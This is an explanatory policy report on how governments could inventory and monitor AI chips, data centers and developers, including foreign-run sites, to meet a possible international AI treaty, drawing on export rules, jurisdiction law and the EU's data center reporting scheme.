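# Can governments monitor the AI computing power and AI developers within their borders?

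## What a treaty would require a government to know

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would bind states, but companies own most of the chips, run most of the data centers and train most of the models that it would try to limit. A government that signed one would be promising other governments that private firms inside its borders, some of them foreign, will behave in certain ways. It could keep that promise only if it knew what those firms were doing.

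No treaty in force limits AI computing power or obliges states to report it. The latest steps in that direction are statements. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. In November a France-led declaration, backed by Japan, Norway, Anthropic and OpenAI among others, promised more sharing of information about serious incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as non-binding. The same month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement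 from the talks records the agreement, and Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Any account of what a treaty would require of governments therefore has to rely on published proposals.

One of the most concrete draft treaties is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Article V would give each party 120 days to locate and inventory the groups of AI chips the agreement covers and consolidate them at sites inspectors can reach. After that, the party would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and accept on-site inspections. The numbers in such drafts are tentative. The commentary to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, calls the draft's thresholds guesses and notes that under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country settled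 the details of inspection separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Compute, chips and training runs

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, which are processors built for the calculations that AI needs. Analysts usually measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. A data center houses the chips and supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts by December 2025.

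A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which counts as one FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of them for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40 percent of that speed. The total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6, or about 10^25 FLOP. At that level, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, though the largest runs now use far more. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take 60 days.

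The example shows why the wording of a treaty's limit matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, explains that a compute threshold can refer to either total FLOP or speed. Speed is measured in FLOP per second or in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. An inspector can check a limit on speed by looking at the hardware. A limit on total FLOP is harder to check because someone has to establish how long the machines ran and what they were running.

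### Why the proposals rest on compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for monitoring compute. Developers need data, algorithms and compute. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in one system drawing a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip or switch off a customer's access, and quantifiable because officials can count chips and add up their speed. Sastry and colleagues add that a handful of firms control key steps in making the chips.

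The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* focuses on compute partly because even developers cannot reliably verify many properties of their own models, since the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are inadequate. But outsiders could verify, now or soon, the amount of compute, its rough location and how it is divided between training and use.

All three properties are weaker in practice. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise governments to track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers, which they think may be hard to detect. They also warn that distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, could let a developer do a large run on separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Exclusion is also incomplete, because a developer denied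 computing power in one country can rent it in another.

Chips are easy to count from inside a server hall but much harder to count from outside. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and analysis from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, a more than fivefold range.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms and hardware erode any fixed limit, and that some narrow models can be dangerous even when trained with little compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That comparison covers only some benchmarks and counts parameters rather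 than FLOP, but a government still should not assume that a small training run is safe. Monitoring compute can show where the biggest runs are possible and who could carry them out, but a government would have to assess separately whether a given model is dangerous.

### From the treaty to the server hall

A state that ratifies the 2025 draft probably owns few of the chips in question, so it first needs a law that requires owners and operators (the companies that run the data centers) to report what they hold and lets officials inspect it. It also needs a national authority to collect and check the reports, deal with the treaty organization, and compile a declaration, the state's formal account of what is on its territory. Under the draft, other parties and a joint technical body would then test the declaration by inspecting sites, comparing documents with inventories, and accompanying domestic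 officials when chips move. Unless the law already existed, the state would have to pass it, set up the authority, and compile the declaration within the 120 days.

The draft cites precedents for the declaration. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships, and the 1991 START I treaty came with an agreement to share the locations of declared strategic arms. But those governments were declaring their own ships and missiles. A government declaring AI chips must first get the information from private owners, and it needs the law and the authority to do that, as a navy ministry listing its own ships did not.

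In a variant that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm renting out the compute would confirm the notification before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. Much of the technical literature has similar limits. Scher and Thiergart mainly consider the United States and China checking on each other, with the state already involved in the major projects, and *How to Catch a GPU* excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions from its scope. These limits are reasonable for a technical paper, but they leave out most of what an ordinary government would spend its time on.

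The authority would need to know where the data centers are, what chips they hold, and what their users train on them. Each answer depends on the one before. Scher and Thiergart would have a data center record what its chips do, and then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. That calculation is invalid if the chip count is wrong, and even an accurate count at every known site leaves out the chips at undeclared sites.

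A government can fail at all this without cheating. In "On Compliance" (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed non-compliance to ambiguous treaty language, the parties' limited capacity to carry out their commitments, and the time that social and economic change takes. Their point about capacity fits AI closely. To carry out a treaty aimed at private conduct, a state has to build a domestic system of legislation, regulation and enforcement, and some states lack the means. Incapacity in this sense means that a state fails to meet an obligation because it lacks law, staff, money or information, rather than will. A rival "enforcement" school, which holds that states break treaties mainly when they benefit from doing so, gives incapacity much less weight.

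### Where the compute is

The number of governments that would face a heavy task depends on where the chips are, and most are in the United States. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, so the Chinese figure may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the United States' share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at around 75 percent and the European Union's at less than 5 percent.

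Everyone else shares the remaining 18 percent or so, on Epoch AI's figures. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year, and 18 percent of that would be about 3 million. The 10,000 chips in the training example, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, are 0.06 percent of the world's stock, so a country can host that many even if its share rounds to zero.

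Counting sites instead of compute gives a very different distribution. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on an Oxford survey of public cloud services, which rent computing to any paying customer. The survey found 132 hubs with AI capabilities, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. The EU has slightly more hubs than the United States but, on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, less than a fifteenth as much compute. The survey leaves out clusters that companies keep for themselves, but even so, a treaty organization would learn very little from a list of addresses without chip counts.

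Scher and Thiergart say concentration helps because it reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. This is right for a first agreement between the largest powers, but the concentration may not last. It arose without a treaty, and strict rules in the United States would give developers a reason to go elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data center takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. (Their baseline ignores the effects of the recent war with Iran.) A country with nothing to declare when it ratifies a treaty could be hosting important data centers two years later.

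### Four kinds of state

What a government has to find out, and from whom, depends on its place in the industry:

- Profile A: a state with little or no large-scale AI compute.
- Profile B: a state that hosts large sites run mainly by foreign firms, such as the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia.
- Profile C: a state that is home to frontier developers, above all the United States and China.
- Profile D: a state that makes AI chips, essential parts for them or the equipment to produce them, such as Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

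A country can fit more than one profile. The United States and China belong in D as well as C. South Korea belongs in both A and D. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list it, with Australia and Italy, among the US allies that have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips, but it makes much of the memory that those chips depend on.

An earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), groups countries by what their public cloud hardware is good for. Countries in the "Compute North" have hardware that can train models, those in the "Compute South" have hardware better suited to running them, and those in the "Compute Desert" have neither. This grouping works well for questions about access to AI, but for a treaty duty it also matters who operates the hardware, because the same cluster is much easier to monitor when its operator answers to the local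 government.

Most governments are in profile A. The Oxford survey found public cloud AI compute in 33 countries, only 24 of which had hardware for training. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* lists 32 host countries and more than 150 without. *The geography of AI compute*, on the OECD's website, describes an earlier pilot that identified cloud regions in 39 economies in 2023. By any of these counts, more than 150 of the 193 members of the United Nations have no such compute. Their declarations would be short, but they would still need some way to know that they have none and to notice when that changes.

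Governments in profile C have far more to monitor, but their courts can reach the developers' headquarters, staff and records. Governments in profile D need to monitor only a few factories. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Profile B is the hardest case. The state has the treaty duty because the buildings and chips are on its soil, but the operator's head office and customer records may be in another country and the customer in a third. The operator is also often larger than the ministry seeking information from it. By Epoch AI's count, five American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese developers rent heavily abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips supply about a fifth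 of China's AI compute as of November 2026, and a third of what it can use for the most advanced models.

The US government has tried to get this information itself. According to ChinaTalk, a US rule of November 16, 2026 requires suppliers to get a license before they send chips to a foreign data center where Chinese firms can use more than about 760 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would need about 13 months for the 10^25 FLOP run. Under the rule, a data center that does not answer questions about its customers counts as potentially in violation. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. If the department does, US officials may learn who is renting machines in Malaysia before Malaysian officials do. If Malaysia needed the same facts for a treaty declaration, it would have to obtain them through its own law or ask the US government.

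## Gaining legal authority over data centers run by foreign companies

Malaysia could pass a law covering foreign-run data centers at any time, because international law lets a state regulate what happens on its own territory. The servers would also be difficult to move abroad. Getting a foreign operator to comply is harder than passing the law.

### Making rules and enforcing them

A state's jurisdiction is its legal authority over a person, place or activity. For data centers, the two most important grounds for claiming jurisdiction are territory and nationality. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place within its borders or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A data center in Malaysia run by an American company is therefore subject to Malaysian law because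 of its location and, at the same time, to American law because of its operator.

Both principles concern who may make rules. A state's power to enforce its rules is much narrower. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, and this is still the starting point for lawyers. The United States can order an American company to report on its servers in Malaysia, and fine the company at home if it refuses, but it cannot send officers to inspect the servers unless Malaysia agrees. Malaysia can inspect the servers, but it cannot search an office in Seattle.

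*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between claiming legal authority over a data center and controlling it. Several governments may claim authority over the same data center, but whether any of them gains control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

### One site, four governments

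In a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement, a Malaysian company owns land and a building in Johor. A Singaporean firm leases the building, fills it with 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips and runs the site. It rents all the chips to a developer headquartered in China, whose engineers log in from Shenzhen.

| Government | Ground for its claim | What it can compel | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The site is on its territory | Entry, a chip count, seizure of machines, a power cut; documents and testimony from the landowner and local staff | Search the operator's head office, or make the developer explain a training run |
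| Singapore | The operator is its company | Contracts, the customer's identity, billing records and usage logs, wherever the operator keeps them | Inspect the hall without Malaysia's consent |
| United States | The chips contain US technology | A license before the chips ship or change use, on pain of losing future supplies | Enter the site or seize the chips |
| China | The developer is its company | The developer's own records of what it trained | Inspect the hall, or take records from the operator in Singapore |

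A treaty declaration needs information from nearly every row of the table. Malaysian inspectors could count the chips in a day or two, but servers training a model look much like servers answering chatbot queries. The landowner knows the rent and perhaps the electricity bill. The local technicians know which machines have failed, but may never have seen the customer's name. Singapore can get that name and the number of chip-hours sold. Only the developer knows what it trained, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids it to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

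Malaysia does have one strong source of leverage, the site's power supply. A credible threat to disconnect it may persuade a head office in Singapore to open its files, even though no Malaysian court can compel it to. But the threat is crude, because carrying it out would hurt the landowner and scare off other investors, and the operator knows this.

If the operator were American, the second and third rows would merge, and the US government could seek authority over the site through both the company and the chips.

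### How often the operator is foreign

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how common this is. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects". They reviewed every entry by hand and used Google and industry databases where Perplexity gave no clear result. They counted a company as an "operator" if it ran the data center or sold cloud services from it. Few projects have public chip counts, so they weighted each project by its investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

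| Home of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign countries | 12% | negligible | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American firms run fewer than one in five data center projects, but their projects tend to be more expensive. In 26 countries, American firms accounted for all the investment value held by American and Chinese operators. In eight others, mostly in Africa and South Asia, Chinese firms did.

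The researchers call the 48 percent figure an initial estimate, and it is only precise enough to support "roughly half." Projects with no identified operator hold 36 percent of the value, so the true American share within the data set could be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent. The data set also misses many sites in China. It gives Chinese firms 5 percent, including their sites inside China, whereas Epoch AI's figures give China more than a third of the AI compute added outside the United States. The data set counts money for all kinds of data centers and Epoch AI counts AI chips, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain all of it. Adding the missing Chinese sites would lower the American share. The search question probably made the American share look too low, because a question about "sovereign" projects is likely to miss ordinary commercial cloud sites, where American firms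 are strongest. The researchers also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf projects that President Trump announced in May 2025.

The number of projects with no operator listed is more worrying for a host government. Researchers have to leave that field blank when they cannot find the operator's name in the press. A ministry could ask for the name, but it would need a law that obliges someone to answer, and the company that applied for the building permit may be a landowner or a shell company rather than the operator.

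The broad definition of an operator also covers companies that may be able to give a government very different information. The researchers' list includes both Amazon Web Services and Equinix, which largely rents out space for customers' own machines (colocation). An order to Amazon could produce a record of which customer used which chips, while an order to a colocation company might produce only a lease and an electricity reading.

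### Following the chips

The United States claimed authority over foreign data centers through a third route, the hardware, with a rule on rented chips that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, whoever runs them.

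The license requirement applies when a supplier knows that the site gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Those companies have a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers:

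989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 758 H100s are enough to cross the threshold. Newer hardware crosses it with fewer chips. Five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system are enough, or four of the GB300, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The threshold counts only the computing power that restricted customers can use, so a huge site with a small Chinese customer can stay below it. The 2,000 chips rented to one Chinese developer at the Johor site total 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold.

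The operator could not avoid the rule by splitting the chips among three halls of about 667 each if the halls shared work, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, even if their only links are digital. On a plain reading, three halls with no links would each stay under the threshold, but a developer that trained one model across all three would presumably be linking them.

Private companies do most of the checking. A chip supplier must obtain the data center's checks on its customers and be able to show them to the bureau. These checks must cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data center will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that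 is training models for a Chinese company. Operators will therefore have to ask customers whom they are training models for.

The rule departs furthest from ordinary export control in how it treats chips already in place. If a data center starts selling more than the threshold amount to a restricted company, the bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", for which the owner or operator needs a license. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. A site that was already selling a "significant volume" to such companies when the rule came out must get a license within 90 days (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls the same 12 million TPP a reasonable reading.

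It is unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to do this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that its regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. It also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. The bureau now also maintains that a 2023 control has always covered data centers where a restricted company is the purchaser or uses more than half of the compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. If a court agreed with the critics, the control on new shipments would probably survive, but the bureau might lose its authority over existing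 sites.

Even without a clear court ruling, the threat gives the operator a reason to comply. The United States cannot send inspectors to Johor, but the operator will want Nvidia's next chips, and the bureau can block the sale. The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. So even a host country that has never signed an AI treaty has a reason to know who rents chips on its territory.

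The National Law Review notes that the rule, as written, does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. The same Chinese developer could rent the same 2,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the rule. This omission would matter in a treaty negotiation.

### What Washington learns that the host may not

The rule adds a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. In deciding on licenses it will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates with it. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as recipients, provided that monthly reports go to the bureau. (The data center control has no such exemption. An American operator in Malaysia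 can receive chips without this license but still cannot sell more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company without permission.)

The exporter files these reports, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, although the recipient gets the benefit. A hyperscaler that ships servers to its own site abroad would be reporting on itself. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), each report must give:

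- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the product name, stock number and export-control class
- the TPP, the quantity and the date.

That is most of what a government would need to keep a running count of the chips arriving at American-run sites. The reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so the bureau will know by early February how many B300s reached such sites in Malaysia in January. Unless Malaysia has its own reporting rule, it will have to rely on customs entries, and standard customs codes do not separate AI servers from other computers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

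The US government will probably know more than the host country about new chips at American-run data centers. But the reports it receives cover only chips shipped under the new rule, and they don't show how the chips are used. A host that inspected the sites once and listed the chips would know more than the US government about those installed earlier. If it then required each importer to send it a copy of every monthly report, it could keep the list current with almost no extra work for the company, which has to compile the figures anyway. For data centers run by other companies, the host would have to request the same information under its own law.

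### Conflicting orders

When two governments have authority over one company, they can give it contradictory orders. The best-known source of such conflicts is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. With a valid warrant or other legal order, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data is stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that China also has laws compelling its companies to give the government data, wherever it is stored.

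European law can conflict with US orders for data held abroad. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. An American cloud company with a data center in Frankfurt may therefore have to choose which law to break. The CLOUD Act lets a company ask a US court to set aside an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign government has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Otherwise, the company has to rely on the general willingness of US courts to take foreign law into account.

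The Stored Communications Act, a different American law, is the more practical obstacle for a host trying to monitor compute. It generally forbids American providers to disclose the contents of customers' files directly to a foreign government unless an agreement of that kind applies. The ban is much looser for account records such as names and billing details. A host should therefore ask for the customer's identity, its parent company, and the number of chips and hours it used, but not for the customer's data. Those are the facts a declaration needs first, and the operator can supply them with much less legal risk.

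### Data embassies

Some host countries deliberately give up part of their authority. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep backup copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data center. The servers have embassy-like protections, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the rooms without Estonia's permission. Bahrain went further with a 2018 law that lets foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centers stay under the law of the customer's own country.

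Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the country's communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025, would let foreign law apply in AI data centers on Saudi soil through three types of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would have a data center for its own use, under its own law and with privileges set by a bilateral agreement. In an extended hub, an operator would run a site under a foreign state's law. In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would host customers' content under the law of a foreign state designated by the Saudi authorities.

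Estonia's backups pose no problem for an AI treaty, but a private hub with 50,000 AI chips would pose a serious one. The host would have to declare the chips because they were on its territory, yet it would have promised another government not to enter and count them. When an inspector asked for access, each government could say the other was responsible for granting it. The same problem could arise without bad faith if the governments had negotiated the hub agreement before the treaty existed.

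Governments can easily address this problem when they first draft a hub agreement. The agreement could exempt the customer's data from local law but leave the hardware subject to inspection. Alternatively, the guest state could agree to declare the chips and admit inspectors, while the host declares only the hub's existence and power use. The first option is safer for the host because it can still inspect the hardware itself. A government that has already granted full immunity would have to reopen the agreement and probably offer something in return.

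### A threat to keep American firms at home

All of this assumes that American companies will keep building data centers abroad. On November 20, 2026, four days after his administration released the chip rule, President Trump said they should not. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying "If they do that, they can", but reports that he said they would face "a tremendous tax". He singled out a proposed site in Finland and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials.

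Trump gave no rate, date or list of companies for the tax he threatened. Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* cites Axios's point that Congress imposes federal taxes, and Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. The threat also conflicts with the chip rule, which makes it easier for American companies than for others to bring chips into Malaysia or Brazil. Host countries should not base their plans on the tax, since it may never be enacted.

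If the tax did come, Washington would lose some of its own authority. Richardson and colleagues describe American operators as giving Washington leverage over computing power abroad that export controls on new chips do not provide. If an American firm declines to build a site, the project may go to a local or Chinese operator, over which the United States has no jurisdiction based on nationality. The host country would then face fewer conflicts with American law, but it would also lose the American operator's customer checks and monthly reports.

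### What to secure before approving a site

It is simpler for a host government to set conditions in a data center's first permit than to add them after construction. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns Washington that host states may gain leverage over American companies because the sites are so expensive to relocate. But once a site is built, the host may have less legal freedom, since an investment treaty or a contract can entitle the company to compensation if the government changes the terms.

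The permit's first condition should give officials the right to enter every hall at short notice, open the racks, read serial numbers, and bring foreign inspectors if a treaty requires it. A right to enter "the premises" is too vague, because customers in a colocation building keep their machines in locked cages that the building's manager may have no right to open. The permit should therefore require the operator to write the inspection right into every lease.

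The host also needs records it can read without asking a foreign head office. The operator should keep, inside the country, a current list of chips by model and serial number, the name and ultimate parent of each customer, and the chips and hours each customer used. Much of this will exist anyway. Katten advises data center owners to screen their customers' owners, obtain statements about model training, track the compute given to each customer group across linked sites, and reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate a contract. An operator that follows this advice to satisfy the bureau could satisfy the host by giving it a copy of the same records.

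A host government needs someone inside the country whom it can hold responsible for a foreign-run data center. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorized representative in the EU, and a host government could require the same of foreign data center operators. A representative with no assets could not pay a fine, so the government should also ask for a deposit or bank guarantee.

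Finally, the permit needs penalties that the government would be willing to use. If the only penalty is cutting the power, the government will hesitate to punish an operator for failing to hand over a customer list. It could start with a fine, then forbid the operator to install more chips, and suspend the permit only after that. The permit should also require the government's consent before a new operator takes over or the site becomes part of a data embassy. Existing sites will need a general statute with a transition period, because new permit conditions cannot be applied to sites that already have permits.

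Companies may respond to strict rules by building in less demanding countries. Brookings describes countries competing for these sites with abundant energy, quick permits, fast connections to power and large subsidies. It also says that training depends much less on location than serving users does, since a chatbot's servers work best near the people using them. Training sites, which matter most to a treaty on training, are therefore the easiest to build elsewhere, and a small country with few local users can offer companies little reason to stay.

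The cost of inspection is unlikely to drive foreign operators away. A site that rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would earn $480,000 a day at full use, so a permit that arrives a month late would cost the operator about $14 million in revenue. A compliance officer and a few inspection visits a year cost far less. A host government could ask for every power described here and still attract operators if it issued permits quickly.

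Companies have better reason to worry about their secrets. Brookings lists a host's legal power to compel disclosure or alter operations among the security risks of building abroad, and a developer will not put its best model where local officials can demand a copy. The host can address much of that concern by writing permits that limit its inspectors to hardware and account records. It can do little alone about a neighboring country that sets no conditions. A treaty could help by setting the same minimum conditions for every party, and chip-making states could refuse to supply countries that did not join.

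## Making a national inventory of data centers

A government can enforce permit conditions only at data centers it knows about, and few governments have a full list. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants prepared for the European Commission, found that no member state could say exactly how many data centers it had.

A ministry can start an inventory by requiring operators above a certain size to declare their sites. It then has to compare the declarations with records that other bodies keep for other purposes, such as grid connections and building permits. This comparison matters more than the declarations, because the operators that are most important to find under a treaty may have a reason not to declare their sites.

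### What to ask for, and from whom

Power is the easiest basis for a threshold, since utilities already measure it. The EU's register starts at 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. On the per-chip figures worked out below, that is enough for about 360 Nvidia H100s or 270 of the newer GB200 chips. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier training example would need about 14 megawatts (MW), so the EU's threshold would catch them even if the developer spread them over several sites. But 16 H100s draw only about 22 kilowatts, so under a treaty that covered clusters of 16 chips, the government would have to track the chips themselves.

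A low threshold also covers many data centers that are irrelevant to an AI treaty. In the EU's first round of reporting, 608 data centers above 500 kilowatts reported, but only 272 were above 2 MW and 55 above 10 MW. A small ministry could ask every site above 500 kilowatts for one page giving the address, owner, operator, installed power and whether it holds AI chips. It could then send a longer form to sites that report having AI chips and to all sites above 2 MW.

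The law has to define a site so that an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one data center into several. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (within about 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or an operator. A register could use the same rule, whether or not cables connect the buildings.

The form also has to define what counts as one chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that a GB200 is, strictly speaking, a module containing two B200 processors, and that a standard rack holds 36 modules and 72 processors. People in the industry usually mean the processors when they count GB200s (as this account does), but an operator that read the term literally would count modules and report half as many.

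### The EU's experience with compulsory reporting

Since 2024, the EU has required data centers to report figures such as electricity and water use, for energy policy rather than AI. Article 12 of its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive created the duty, and a March 2024 regulation lists the required figures. Operators report through a national scheme where one exists and otherwise directly to the European Commission's database. According to csoconnect's *Data centres are becoming Europe's most-disclosed infrastructure*, the first reports covered 2023 and were due on September 15, 2024. Later reports are due each May 15.

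By June 2025, 770 data centers had reported for the first round, or 35 percent of an estimated 2,199. The results differed widely by country:

| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The estimated total includes an unknown number of data centers too small to be required to report, so the 35 percent is not a compliance rate. Some of the 770 that reported were also below the 500-kilowatt threshold, and reported voluntarily or under Germany's lower limit of 300 kilowatts. The 608 above 500 kilowatts make up 28 percent of the estimated total, so if that total is right, compliance was at least 28 percent, and higher if many of the data centers that didn't report were small. The total is uncertain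 because it is based partly on a commercial directory that operators join by choice.

Electricity use suggests that some large sites were missing too. The data centers that reported used an average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours each, or about 15 terawatt-hours together. The European Commission's *In focus* (2025) relies on an International Energy Agency estimate that all EU data centers used 70 terawatt-hours in 2024. The years differ, and the larger figure may include server rooms that fall outside the scheme. Even so, the data centers that reported, a third of those listed, seem to have used only about a fifth of the electricity.

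Many operators couldn't easily answer the questions. More than half of the data centers that reported were colocation sites, whose customers often have contracts that keep their data confidential. Uptime Institute (2025), a data center consultancy, notes that colocation operators do not manage their customers' network traffic and can't easily measure it. An AI register should therefore require whoever owns the machines to report the chips, and ask colocation operators only for their customers' names and the power each has reserved.

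The Commission's consultants wrote that Ireland "struggled to implement the necessary systems" to collect the reports. In the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems' to collate data centre*, Lynn Boylan, an opposition member of the European Parliament, blamed the government's light-touch approach to the industry, while the department responsible said it was working with the Commission on improvements. Ireland did have other information, since its statistics office already publishes data centers' total electricity use, compiled from the network companies' meters.

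The submitted reports contained many errors. The consultants judged 76.8 percent of the data centers' entries reliable. For 183 sites, the figures implied an implausible number of hours at full load, often fewer than 50 a year or more than 8,760, the total number of hours in a year. The average installed IT power was 17 MW and the median was 1.3 MW. Given the reported energy use, an average site would have been using only a tenth of its capacity. Two or three operators entering watts instead of kilowatts could explain much of this discrepancy. The consultants have proposed automatic checks that would warn operators as they type, which would be inexpensive to add to any new register.

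In the second round, 104 Dutch data centers reported, 24 more than the year before, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Other lists include 184, 194 or 289 data centers in the Netherlands, so the response rate was between 36 and 57 percent. More than a quarter of the sites that reported, with nearly half of the floor space, left out their energy use.

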